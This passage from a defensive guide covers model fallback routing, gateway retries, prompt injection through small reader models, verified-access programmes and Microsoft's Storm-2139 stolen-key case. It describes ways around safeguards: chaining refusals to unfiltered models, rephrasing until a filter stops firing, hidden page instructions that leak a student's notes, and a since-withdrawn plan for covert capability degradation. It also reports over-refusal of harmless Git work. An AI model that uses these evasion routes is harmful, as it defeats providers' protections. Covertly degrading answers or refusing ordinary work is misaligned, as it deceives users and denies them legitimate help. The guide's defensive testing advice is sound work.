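| **Fraud or harassment** | Refuse if clear, stricter model if unclear | Old and small models are capable enough to do the damage |
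| **Sexual images of real people without their consent** | Refuse | No version should produce them |

A flagged request should go to an older model only if that model has adequate filters of its own and its help is less dangerous than the newer model's. A company has to check both conditions again whenever it changes where flagged requests go. If the older model fails either one and no stricter model is available, the service should refuse the request.

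Requests about professional biology need a different outcome from direct requests for weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A drug developer and someone planning to hurt people could ask about such toxins in the same words.

### How Anthropic's scheme works by category

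Anthropic sets a separate destination for each category of risk. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* with the destinations it announced in June. Each cell shows what happens when a classifier flags a request to the model at the top of the column.

| Category | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
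|---|---|---|---|
| **Offensive cybersecurity** | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| **Dual-use biology** | Opus 5 (Opus 4.8 at launch) | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| **Frontier model development** | Opus 4.8 when introduced | No such classifier | Opus 5 |
| **Distillation** | Opus 4.8 at launch | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

On Opus 5 and 5.5, requests to write exploits, test a system by attacking it or search compiled programs for flaws may go to Opus 4.8. Both models can still scan source code for vulnerabilities and help fix them. Fable 5's filter is broader, and Anthropic warns users to expect frequent hand-offs even in routine security work. A defender who wants to scan source code may therefore do better to choose Opus 5 than to choose Fable 5 and end up with Opus 4.8.

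Flagged cyber requests to Fable 5 skip Opus 5, probably because Opus 5 has a cyber filter that would send many of them on to Opus 4.8 anyway. The newest Fable model, released in November 2026, follows the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the destination for flagged cyber requests and Opus 5 for biology requests.

**Biology.** Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 send questions in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model. Opus 5, which is weaker at long research projects, has no biology fallback and uses safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8.

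The classifiers for frontier model development cover a narrow set of tasks in building the most advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines. Most AI research should not trigger them. Anthropic is concerned that Claude could speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but have weaker safeguards.

**Distillation safeguards** aim to stop people from extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor. Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to copy their internal reasoning, including requests to repeat it word for word, but will still explain an answer. Sending blocked requests to an older model makes sense only if that model's reasoning is worth little to a competitor, which becomes less certain as the models used as fallbacks improve.

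When the first model's broad filter flags a request, the user loses access to the strongest model but still gets an answer from the second model, unless its narrower safeguards also block the request. A user blocked by both can edit the message and try again, or apply for a verified-user programme if their work is legitimate. Anthropic has long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons on its models, so those questions should fail at both stages.

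A fallback list needs a last permitted model, after which the service refuses. Fable 5's system stopped after the second model. At launch, the older Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests, so if the system had kept trying older models until one answered, requests that two sets of safeguards had stopped would have reached it.

In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the less capable model after a hand-off. The user can switch back at any time, but the filter may fire again if the original request is still in the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose a weaker model.

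The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. This protects against harmful requests hidden in documents, but someone who controls a web page could also add text that moves another person's AI agent to an older model. An attacker would benefit if the older model were easier to manipulate with hidden instructions. Anthropic found Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 broadly comparable on such attacks, so the risk from its own hand-off may be small, but a company with a larger gap between its models should test for it.

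Anthropic has made the filters more precise since the launch. In August it rewrote the rules it uses to train the biology classifier, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and biology hand-offs fell by about 85% in its tests. A filter that blocks less may also miss more, so Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that Fable 5.2 later produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Le Goff also describes an outside evaluation in which a request for a plan to make an application more secure still went to Opus 4.8.

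### OpenAI's arrangements after GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI moved away from automatic hand-offs with its next models. When its systems flagged a request to GPT-5.6 in June 2026, they ran an extra safety check before returning the answer. While waiting, users might see an offer to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that did not use the extra check. OpenAI promised that the check would not switch models without telling users, and said its other safeguards still applied to Luna.

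Like Anthropic's hand-off, the offer relied on the weaker model needing less checking. But it pointed a user whose request had just looked suspicious to a route with fewer safeguards, which is reasonable only if Luna's best answer would do little harm. By late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* described only a check followed by an answer or a block, and did not mention a faster model.

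OpenAI's programming interface also refuses flagged requests instead of switching them to another model. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation whose traffic looks suspicious enough can temporarily lose access to the models most capable of hacking, and its requests to them return an error. If the organisation gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible. OpenAI may also block individual requests from customers with zero data retention.

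OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Flagged users can still use the newest model for ordinary work, and OpenAI does not have to maintain an older one to handle their requests.

The drawback is that the most capable model answers any harmful request that gets through. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. In one cyber evaluation it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Fortune noted that it still complied with the other 8.5%. Stricter refusals lower *h* but leave *s* high, so they need to be combined with other safeguards.

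OpenAI tested Astra on self-harm and violence, both alone and with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on these tests. Giving a careful model more context avoids the sudden change of tone that switching models can cause, and it works when the signs are spread over many messages. It does not help people still using an older model without that safeguard.

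### The dispute over silent changes

ChatGPT users noticed the safety routing in September 2025 before OpenAI explained it. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a user who did not ask could mistake the replacement model's reply for one from GPT-4o. People who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner had reason to object, even if the replacement gave safer answers.

Discretion is easier to justify in these conversations than in most, because telling someone that the system has detected distress could upset them further. But the service can label the reply with the model's name without giving the reason beside it, and explain the routing policy elsewhere.

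Anthropic went further in the system card it published with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It planned to make Fable 5's answers less effective for requests aimed at frontier model development, without telling the user. Fable 5 would still have answered these requests itself, so a label showing which model had answered would not have revealed the change.

Understanding AI reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics worried that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model, and that users would have to wonder whether a disappointing answer was deliberately bad. Others accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

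Anthropic backed down late the next day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would instead go visibly to Opus 4.8, as in the other categories. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Anthropic kept the restriction and later put similar classifiers on Opus 5.5.

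Anthropic's explanation describes a real trade-off. It said that visible safeguards have to be robust and take time to build because people can probe them, while invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives. An attacker who sees a switch learns that a particular wording failed and can change it until no notice appears. If the filter's boundary lies exactly where requests become harmful, the first wording that gets through may be only slightly milder than the one that failed. The company therefore has to move the boundary to cover some harmless requests, which means more false positives.

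Hiding the limits was still a mistake. A well-funded competitor could run the same tasks on several models and notice that Fable 5 did unusually badly, while an honest researcher with no reason to suspect interference might publish the bad results. Hidden limits also make the false positive rate hard to check, because people can't complain about mistaken blocks they don't know about. Anthropic uses such complaints to improve its filters.

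A company can make probing harder without hiding the switch to another model. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers stop before the model has produced any output. It charges only where false positives are rarest, so it does not charge for early blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity. The notice can also name the model that answered without revealing the classifier's score or the words that triggered the classifier.

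Even a company that intends to be open about switching models can start before its notices are ready. When OpenAI began rerouting requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, and other software was due to follow within days. Until then, some developers could find out only by checking their logs. Companies should have notices working in all affected software before they start rerouting requests.

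### Why a trained router may not choose better

Anthropic's scheme sends flagged requests to fixed destinations. A company could instead train a *safety router* to predict, from the text of each request, how likely each available model is to answer harmfully, and pick the model with the lowest predicted risk. In tests that Bhatti and Vaddina published in October 2026, this approach added little on unfamiliar types of harm.

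The researchers used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They trained the router on some categories and tested it by having it choose models for requests from the others. They compared it with two simpler policies that send every request to the same model. One uses the model that did best on the training categories, and the other uses the model that did best on the test requests. The table gives the average harm rate for each policy, first with pairs of models and then with all 44.

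| Policy | Two models | All 44 models |
|---|---|---|
| **Best fixed model, chosen in advance** | 0.230 | 0.113 |
| **Safety router** | 0.223 | 0.082 |
| **Best fixed model, chosen with hindsight** | 0.187 | 0.000 |

With two models, the router did only 0.7 percentage points better on average than the fixed model chosen in advance. In 91% of these tests, it sent every request to that model. Almost all of the gain came from occasionally settling on a better single model, rather than from matching individual requests to different models.

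Comparing the same router with the model chosen in hindsight makes it look like a failure, but the comparison is misleading because nobody can choose a model using the results of a test that hasn't been run yet. Suppose Fernhill compares Large 3 and Large 2 on known types of harm, finds harm rates of 2% and 3%, and chooses Large 3. A new type of request then appears, on which Large 3 fails 9% of the time and Large 2 only 4%. A router that fails 7% of the time does worse than Large 2, the best single model in hindsight, but better than Large 3, the model Fernhill actually chose.

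The hindsight problem grows with the number of models. In each set of test requests, at least one of the 44 models happened to give no harmful answers. Choosing the best model in hindsight therefore always yields a score of zero, which no router can beat.

Routers did better on familiar harms. When Bhatti and Vaddina mixed all the categories and split the requests at random, the router beat even the fixed model chosen with hindsight, by 2.4 percentage points for pairs of models. A safety router can therefore be useful if attacks stay similar to those in its training data. But attackers have reason to try new kinds of attack, so a company should keep whole categories of harm out of the training data and test the router on them. It should also choose the fixed model for comparison before looking at the results.

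The evidence is stronger for the direction of the hindsight effect than for its size. Only three of seven collections of safety tests met the standard Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance for showing that unfamiliar categories make the problem worse. The effect also varied with the choice of judge. Across all 44 models, hindsight lowered the harm rate by 11.3 percentage points when a harmful verdict from either of two AI judges counted, but by only 1.2 points when one of the judges was used alone.

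The safeguards around a model can matter more than the choice of model. In another set of tests, attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read. GPT-4o's harm rate was 47.7% without a defence and 6.8% with the strongest one. Bhatti and Vaddina conclude that a router should choose between combinations of model and defence. A fallback rule should likewise specify both.

The destination of a flagged request can determine whether an attack on the detector succeeds. Bhatti and Vaddina used recorded runs to simulate a system that leaves a task with an agent if the agent points out a hidden malicious instruction, and otherwise gives the task to a fallback model. An attacker who knew that the agent was GPT-5.4 could choose wording that cut the share of runs in which it pointed out the instruction from 22.6% to 3.0%. More tasks then went to the fallback model, and the estimated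 harm rose or fell depending on which model that was. A company should therefore measure how well its filter detects attacks and how often its fallback route gives harmful answers when an attacker deliberately sends requests there.

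## Set up retries and fallbacks in applications and agents

An application developer can use one line of configuration to undo a provider's careful choice of where flagged requests go. If retry software counts a refusal as a failure, it sends a harmful request to one model after another until one answers, even if the user asked only once.

OpenRouter gives developers access to models from many companies. By default, it switches to the next model on a developer's list when the first is down, has hit a rate limit or refuses because of content moderation, according to its *Model Fallbacks* guide. The sample code lists MythoMax, an open model with 13 billion weights, as the fallback for one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. OpenRouter's separate guide to reliability lists "try an unfiltered model" as the remedy for a moderation refusal.

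That advice makes sense when an oversensitive filter keeps blocking a developer's harmless requests. But the gateway doesn't distinguish harmless blocked requests from harmful ones, so it forwards both.

### How gateways treat refusals

Cloudflare's AI Gateway also moves to the next model after any error by default, and developers can set it to do the same after a timeout, according to Cloudflare's *Fallbacks*. In Vercel's gateway, any error can trigger a fallback, and Vercel's sample list of models ends with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

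LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, gives developers more control. Its *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes three lists of backup models: one for content-policy violations, one for prompts that are too long, and one for all other errors. A developer can name several backups for outages and a single approved model for refusals.

However, leaving the content-policy list empty may not prevent LiteLLM from sending a refused prompt to another model. When a prompt is too long and the model has no rule for that error, LiteLLM uses the general list, and it may treat a content-policy error the same way. According to another page of LiteLLM's documentation, the general list covers any error. An administrator should test this with a real refusal. The surest option is to disable fallbacks altogether for a particular access key, but anyone using that key then loses outage recovery.

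LiteLLM also checks whether the caller has permission to use each backup model directly, and skips the model if the caller doesn't or if the permission lookup fails. Earlier releases ran the fallback regardless of permission, and an administrator can still switch the check off. At Fernhill, running without the check could let a student's request reach the staff tool's fine-tuned model during an outage, even though students can't log in to the staff tool.

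Moving an application between gateways can change its behaviour even if its fallback code stays the same. OpenRouter accepts a `fallbacks` setting in the same format as Anthropic's. Anthropic's own service applies the setting only when a safety classifier declines a request, but OpenRouter also applies it after outages and rate limits. Bifrost, a competing gateway, instead passes Anthropic's default setting through to Anthropic in release 1.6.5-opus-5.

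Even switching between two hosts of the same model can matter, because one may have compressed the model too heavily. OpenRouter switches hosts automatically, and its reliability guide shows developers how to exclude hosts that do this. Each backup host therefore needs its own matched test.

### Handle outages and refusals differently

If an outage prevents a model from answering, software should retry and then use a backup with comparable protection. If the request is refused, either because a safeguard blocked it or because the model declined it, the software should stop, or try only a model that the company has approved for that kind of request.

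Suppose Fernhill's gateway has a chain of three models: Large 3, Small 3 and Open 1, an open model that another company hosts. Their harm rates are 2%, 12% and 40%. A student asks for a message to blackmail a classmate, and the filter on Large 3 blocks the request and returns an error. If the gateway treats every error alike, this happens:

1. The gateway reads the error as a failure and sends the request to Small 3.
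2. The filter on Small 3 blocks it as well, so the gateway moves on.
3. Open 1 has no filter and writes the message.
4. The app displays the message, and the gateway logs a successful recovery.

If the gateway handles refusals separately, it recognises the first error as a content-policy block and returns the refusal to the student without sending the request to Open 1. Fernhill might have approved Large 2 as a second attempt for other kinds of request, such as an ambiguous biology question. The gateway would then try Large 2 once and stop, whatever the result.

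The table shows how often a harmful request gets a harmful answer under different rules. Large 2 has a harm rate of 3%. The figures assume that the models fail independently and that every refusal reaches the gateway as an error.

| Rule | All models working | Large 3 down |
|---|---|---|
| **Every error leads to the next model** | 48.3% | 47.2% |
| **Refusals stop** | 2% | 12% |
| **Refusals go once to Large 2, then stop** | 4.9% | 14.6% |
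| **Refusals stop, and Large 2 replaces Small 3 as first backup** | 2% | 3% |

Under the first rule, the gateway automatically does for every user what a determined attacker would do by hand. Stopping at refusals removes nearly all of that risk while Large 3 is working. During an outage, though, harmful requests still go to Small 3, so the backups need to meet the same minimum standard as the models in a router's pool. Large 2 may cost more per request than Small 3, but Fernhill pays the difference only during outages.

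Users can cause some of these failures themselves by sending enough requests to hit a rate limit or pasting in more text than a model can process. The POODLE attack on web encryption also worked by causing failures that triggered a fallback. Fernhill can limit each student separately, so that one student can't exhaust the whole school's allowance, and reject overlong text before it enters the chain. Zuplo's *AI Gateway Fallback Model (v2) Policy* also lets developers name a separate backup for when a usage limit is exhausted, which could be a better-protected model than the one used for ordinary errors.

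Applications should also retry the same model only after timeouts, rate limits and server errors, not after refusals. Cloudflare's *Automatically retry on upstream provider failures on AI Gateway* (2026) describes a feature that retries a failed request up to five times without any change to the application, so its developers may not know about it. Retrying the same model is not a downgrade, but if each attempt has a 2% chance of producing harmful output, five independent attempts have a 9.6% chance of producing it at least once. The real increase is probably smaller for classifier blocks, because a classifier that has blocked a request will usually block it again.

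### Refusals that look like successful answers

When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the developer receives a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" rather than an error, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If the classifier acted before the model wrote anything, the response contains no text.

A gateway that reacts only to errors would correctly return this response to the application. The application's own code may then cause the downgrade, because a program that expects a paragraph or a filled-in form can mistake an empty answer for a technical fault and ask another model. OpenRouter encourages developers to check answers themselves, because a bad answer without an error does not trigger its fallback. These checks should start with the stop reason.

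Many developers will have to write this code. AWS warns customers that Fable 5 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models and tells them to treat refusals as a primary response path.

### Anthropic's fallback settings and common mistakes

Anthropic can run the fallback on its own servers, where only a classifier's refusal triggers the second model. If the first model hits a rate limit or server error, the developer receives that error unchanged. If the second model is overloaded, the developer receives the original refusal.

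Developers can name up to three fallback models, but only from those Anthropic permits for the model they requested. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted fallbacks for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and only Opus 4.8 for Opus 5. Since July 2026 developers have also been able to choose a "default" mode, in which Anthropic picks the fallback by category of risk and lets the refusal stand where it recommends none. The default mode is the better choice for most applications, because a developer's own list stays the same until somebody edits it, even if Anthropic changes its recommendations.

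The fallback setting is easy to omit because every call has to include it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for the model's launch, explains that no switch turns fallback on for a whole account or session. Retry buttons, "regenerate" features and calls that continue a task after a tool has run often build their own requests, and any of them can leave the setting out. Anthropic also lists error handlers and background workers, and notes that the setting does not carry over to model calls made from inside a tool.

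These omissions are safe on their own, because a call without the setting returns the refusal. They become risky when a developer notices that the retry button keeps failing and adds a handler that tries other models until one works. Anthropic enforces its list of permitted models when its servers run the fallback, and when a developer claims the billing credit for a retry. A retry without the credit is an ordinary request to another model, so only the developer's code limits which model receives it.

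A better fix is to build all requests in one shared function that always sets the fallback explicitly. Anthropic advises against relying on a global flag or a stored setting, which can stop matching the requests being sent.

Streaming also changes what the fallback model receives. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text the first model has already written. Without streaming, it answers without seeing that text. A company that tests only one of these modes could miss a case in which the weaker fallback model completes an answer it would not have started.

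### Platforms without server-side fallback

Fable 5 launched with server-side fallback on the Anthropic API and Claude Platform on AWS. At the time, Bricken and colleagues listed the feature as unavailable on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry and Anthropic's batch service. The table shows where it was available in December.

| Service | Launch | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude API** | Yes | Yes |
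| **Claude Platform on AWS** | Yes | Unclear |
| **Amazon Bedrock** | No | No |
| **Google Cloud, run by Google** | No | No |
| **Google Cloud, run by Anthropic** | Not yet offered | Yes |
| **Microsoft Foundry** | No | No |
| **Message Batches** | No | No |

The Anthropic-run service on Google Cloud opened on 22 October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The entry for Claude Platform on AWS is uncertain because Anthropic's current guide doesn't list it as a supported service, but the fallback credit page still describes a list of permitted models there. Customers on that platform should send a test request.

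Where server-side fallback is unavailable, developers can retry refusals from their own machines, using either a component in Anthropic's software development kits or their own code. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback on any platform.

Batch jobs need particular care. Anthropic marks a refused item in a batch as "succeeded" and records the refusal inside it. A developer who wants a second attempt has to collect the refused items and resubmit them. At Fernhill, the script for this would belong to the data team, whose overnight marking job already bypasses the output classifier. If the script sent every refused essay to the cheapest model, it would recreate the three-model chain for the requests most likely to be harmful.

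### When one agent in a team falls back

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A large task may involve several agents, each with its own conversation. Bricken and colleagues explain that when a classifier blocks one agent's request, only that agent moves to the fallback model, while the others stay on Fable 5.

This keeps one flagged file from slowing an entire project. It also means Opus 4.8 might complete the flagged step while a coordinating agent on Fable 5 plans the steps before and after it and uses the result. Fable 5's classifiers may catch the result when the coordinating agent reads it, but a company shouldn't assume they will, so testers should judge what the whole team of agents produces.

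Automatic retries multiply in the same way. One instruction from a user can lead to refusals in several agents, so Anthropic recommends a retry limit for each request, not for each turn or session. The first agent's refusals could use up a shared limit and leave the others without a fallback. The company running the agents still needs to cap the total, or a large team of agents could repeat a harmful request many times without anyone noticing.

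### Small models that read for larger ones

Having a large model read hundreds of web pages for an agent is expensive, so developers often give the reading to a small model and save the large one for planning. Anthropic's *Features overview* describes one version of this design, the "advisor tool", in which a faster model does the work and consults a more capable one for plans and corrections.

The small model is then the first to read any *prompt injection*, an instruction an attacker has hidden in a web page, file or email for an AI system to follow. Suppose Fernhill builds a research helper in which Small 3 reads websites and Large 3 writes the report. An attacker's page contains hidden text telling AI systems to send the student's notes to an outside address. If Small 3 can use tools, it may follow the instruction immediately, and Large 3's better resistance makes no difference. If Small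 3 has no tools, it can still copy the instruction into its summary. Large 3 then receives the instruction from another part of its own system, with no sign that it came from an outside website.

Let *r*ˢ be the chance that the small model obeys a hidden instruction or passes it on, *r*ᴸ the chance that the large model would obey it when reading the page directly, and *q* the chance that the large model acts on an instruction it finds in the summary. For a small reader without tools, the risk is *r*ˢ × *q*, so the arrangement is safer than letting the large model read the page only if

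*r*ˢ × *q* < *r*ᴸ

If Small 3 passes on 20% of hidden instructions and Large 3 would obey 5% when reading directly, the small reader lowers the risk only if *q*, the chance that Large 3 obeys an instruction passed on to it, is below 25%. A small reader can therefore make the system safer if the developer gives it no tools and has the large model treat its summaries as untrusted. If the small reader has tools, the risk is at least as high as the chance that it obeys a hidden instruction, however careful the large model is.

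A company has to measure these rates for its own models. A model's harm rate on jailbreaks is a poor substitute, because a hidden instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a file, and be dangerous only because of who wrote it. A classifier for harmful content may not flag such an instruction. The test should include any defences around the model.

During an outage, the reader model's fallback may be even smaller, or may never have been tested for prompt injection. The same may be true of the older model that takes over when text on a page triggers a classifier.

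Limits on tools help because they apply whichever model is in use. In October 2026 Anthropic changed the page-fetching tool in its Managed Agents service so that it opens only addresses that have already appeared in certain places, such as the user's messages or search results, and not those that appear only in the model's own output. A hidden instruction might cause a weak model to put private data into a made-up web address, but the tool will return an error instead of opening it. Fernhill could also have Small 3 return only fixed fields, such as a title, a date and a few figures, which leave less room for an instruction than a free-form summary does.

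### A review checklist for fallback chains

The tests below belong in a copy of the system that real users can't reach. In some cases, they require real failures. Since version 1.85.0, for example, the LiteLLM proxy has ignored the flags that developers once used to simulate failures, and its documentation recommends triggering an actual provider error. For refusals, a harmless request known to trip the filter works as well as a harmful one.

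Testing software can also hide refusals among ordinary failures. Inspect, the evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute, normally scores both as zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes an option that reports refusals as errors instead. Inspect also ignores its fallback setting, with a warning, on Bedrock, Vertex, Azure and batch jobs, so a passing test on Anthropic's own service is little evidence about the others.

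| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| **Refusals stop or go only to approved models** | Send a request that the first model blocks, and confirm from each provider's records that no unapproved model received it |
| **The application recognises a refusal without an error** | Feed it a successful response with no text and the stop reason "refusal", and confirm that it does not try another model |
| **Retries exclude refusals** | Send a blocked request and count the calls to the first model; there should be one |
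| **Every outage backup meets the minimum standard** | Disconnect the models one at a time and run the matched test on whichever model takes over |
| **One user can't force a switch for harmful requests** | Exceed the rate limit and the length limit from a test account, and confirm that it gets an error or an equally protected model |
| **Fallback respects access rights** | Disconnect the first model and send a request from an account that may not use the backup; the request should fail |
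| **The chain ends** | Make every model fail, and confirm that the application returns an error after the planned number of attempts |
| **Every code path uses the same rule** | Trigger a refusal from the main screen, the retry button, a tool continuation and a background job, and compare the results |
| **Platforms and modes behave as expected** | Repeat the refusal test on each cloud platform, with and without streaming, and in a batch |
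| **A team of agents stays within limits** | Make one agent's request trip the filter, record which model each agent uses afterwards, and review the combined output |
| **Readers resist hidden instructions** | Hide a harmless instruction in a test page, such as adding a certain word to the report, and repeat the test with every model that might read it |

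## Control access to endpoints with fewer filters

Some endpoints have fewer filters by design, because the people who use them need answers that general filters block. A security tester has to attack a client's system to find out whether a criminal could, and a biologist developing a vaccine has to ask about the virus. A content moderator needs a model that will read abuse and classify it. Filters can't identify who is making a request. In OpenAI's example, a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a programmer who wants to repair them or from someone who wants to break in.

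The filters also block work that looks harmless. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding tool to find interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a program that records changes to code. The tool refused, and the error message pointed to an application form for verified access.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft check who is asking and give approved customers access with fewer safeguards. Loosening the filters for everyone would help attackers as well as defenders.

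### One model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Mythos 5, the less filtered version of Fable 5, launched at the same price but only for approved users. In most work, users won't notice the difference in safeguards. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 when no classifier redirects a request. But in tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody tried to evade them in those tests.

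Anthropic lifts the safeguards by subject. At launch, it gave its cyberdefence partners Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. For biologists, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A hacker who stole a vaccine laboratory's login would then get little help with hacking. The next pair of models works the same way. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 is available only through access programmes.

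In May 2026, OpenAI gave some defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 made less restrictive mainly by training it to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) compares three levels of access on two tasks. The first task was to write a demonstration attack for a published flaw, which a defender could use to check a repair. Standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer checks, while GPT-5.5 with verified access wrote the attack. The second task was to try the attack on a live system. GPT-5.5 with verified access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for the attack and ran it successfully against a test server.

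Anthropic can withdraw the extra permission by switching a classifier back on, and the customer keeps the same model. OpenAI would have to cut off access to GPT-5.5-Cyber or put new filters around it, because that model's permissiveness comes from its weights.

### How the access programmes compare

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak, with two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Microsoft's approval process covers content filters on the models it sells through its Azure cloud.

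| Programme | Who qualifies | What is relaxed | What stays blocked or forbidden | How the provider watches use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI Daybreak** | Adults and organisations for Blue, organisations for Red | Refusals on certain models; Red adds specialised cyber models | Malicious or unauthorised work, such as stealing credentials | Misuse monitoring |
| **Anthropic Cyber Verification** | Individuals and organisations for the lowest tier, organisations for the other two | Cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Extortion, mass destruction of data and other listed harms | Stored records and human review of automated flags, by default |
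| **Anthropic Life Sciences Verification** | Verified research organisations | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Offensive hacking, under the original plan | 30-day records by default |
| **Microsoft modified filters** | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme | Content filters, partly or fully | Content that breaks Microsoft's code of conduct | Abuse monitoring, unless Microsoft approves changes to that too |

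**OpenAI** requires a higher tier for its more capable models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red does so on GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. However, on the original GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models, OpenAI lets Blue users have reduced refusals if their organisation has Red approval. A company that obtains Red for its testers may therefore also reduce refusals on these models for its Blue users, which administrators could easily miss.

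**Anthropic's cyber programme** has three tiers, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks and writing exploits. Specialized Access is for the few teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. An earlier version of the rules explains the programme's limit. Verification could unlock activities with legitimate defensive uses, but not those that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware.

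**The life sciences programme** is newer and harder to enter. Anthropic set it up with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by August 2026. IntuitionLabs (2026) described it as invite-only in September, though Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now says researchers can apply. In OpenAI's counterpart for biology, the company considers applicants' biosafety and security controls before allowing more detailed answers, and still blocks content associated with weapons. Its terms limit customers to the research they described in their applications.

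**Microsoft** deals mostly with a different kind of content, the hateful or sexual material that its filters block but a moderation team may need to process in large amounts. Any customer can adjust the severity threshold, but turning a filter partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. Its code of conduct applies at every setting, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing in the case described below. With the filter off, Microsoft relies on the model's own refusals and on noticing breaches to enforce that code.

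Eligible customers can also ask Microsoft to modify its abuse monitoring, which may make a breach harder to notice. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when no person reviews the results. Each request can be reasonable by itself, but an account with both approvals loses two layers of protection, so whoever approves the second request should know about the first.

### Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 case

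All these programmes rely less on filtering each request and more on checking who holds the account. Software usually identifies its account with an *API key*, a long string of characters that it sends with each request. Anyone who has the key gets the customer's permissions, so a stolen key or a resold login can give people who would have failed the provider's identity check access to endpoints with fewer filters.

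Microsoft has taken legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139, which it accuses of running a business that used stolen keys. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected customer credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft divides the members into creators, who wrote tools; providers, who adapted the tools and sold access in tiers; and users, who made images.

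The court papers allege that the group produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft also accuses three users of entering its systems through somebody else's account, but it found no prohibited content made by them. A filter for harmful images would therefore not have detected those three.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. It sued under laws against computer fraud, the circumvention of copyright protections, trademark abuse and racketeering, and added two claims under Virginia law. The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation. The court papers became public in January 2025. Members of the group began blaming one another, and some posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's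 lawyers online.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. It said it was preparing referrals to police in several countries.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of its cases, says the seizures cut off the group's income. It reports no final judgment or arrests in this case, although it lists prison sentences in another. The details of the scheme therefore remain Microsoft's allegations, and the clearest result is that the group lost its website and sales.

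According to Microsoft, the group gained access with stolen keys but also needed custom software to get around the filters. An account approved for full filter control would have made much of that software unnecessary, so its key would be worth more to a thief than an ordinary account's key.

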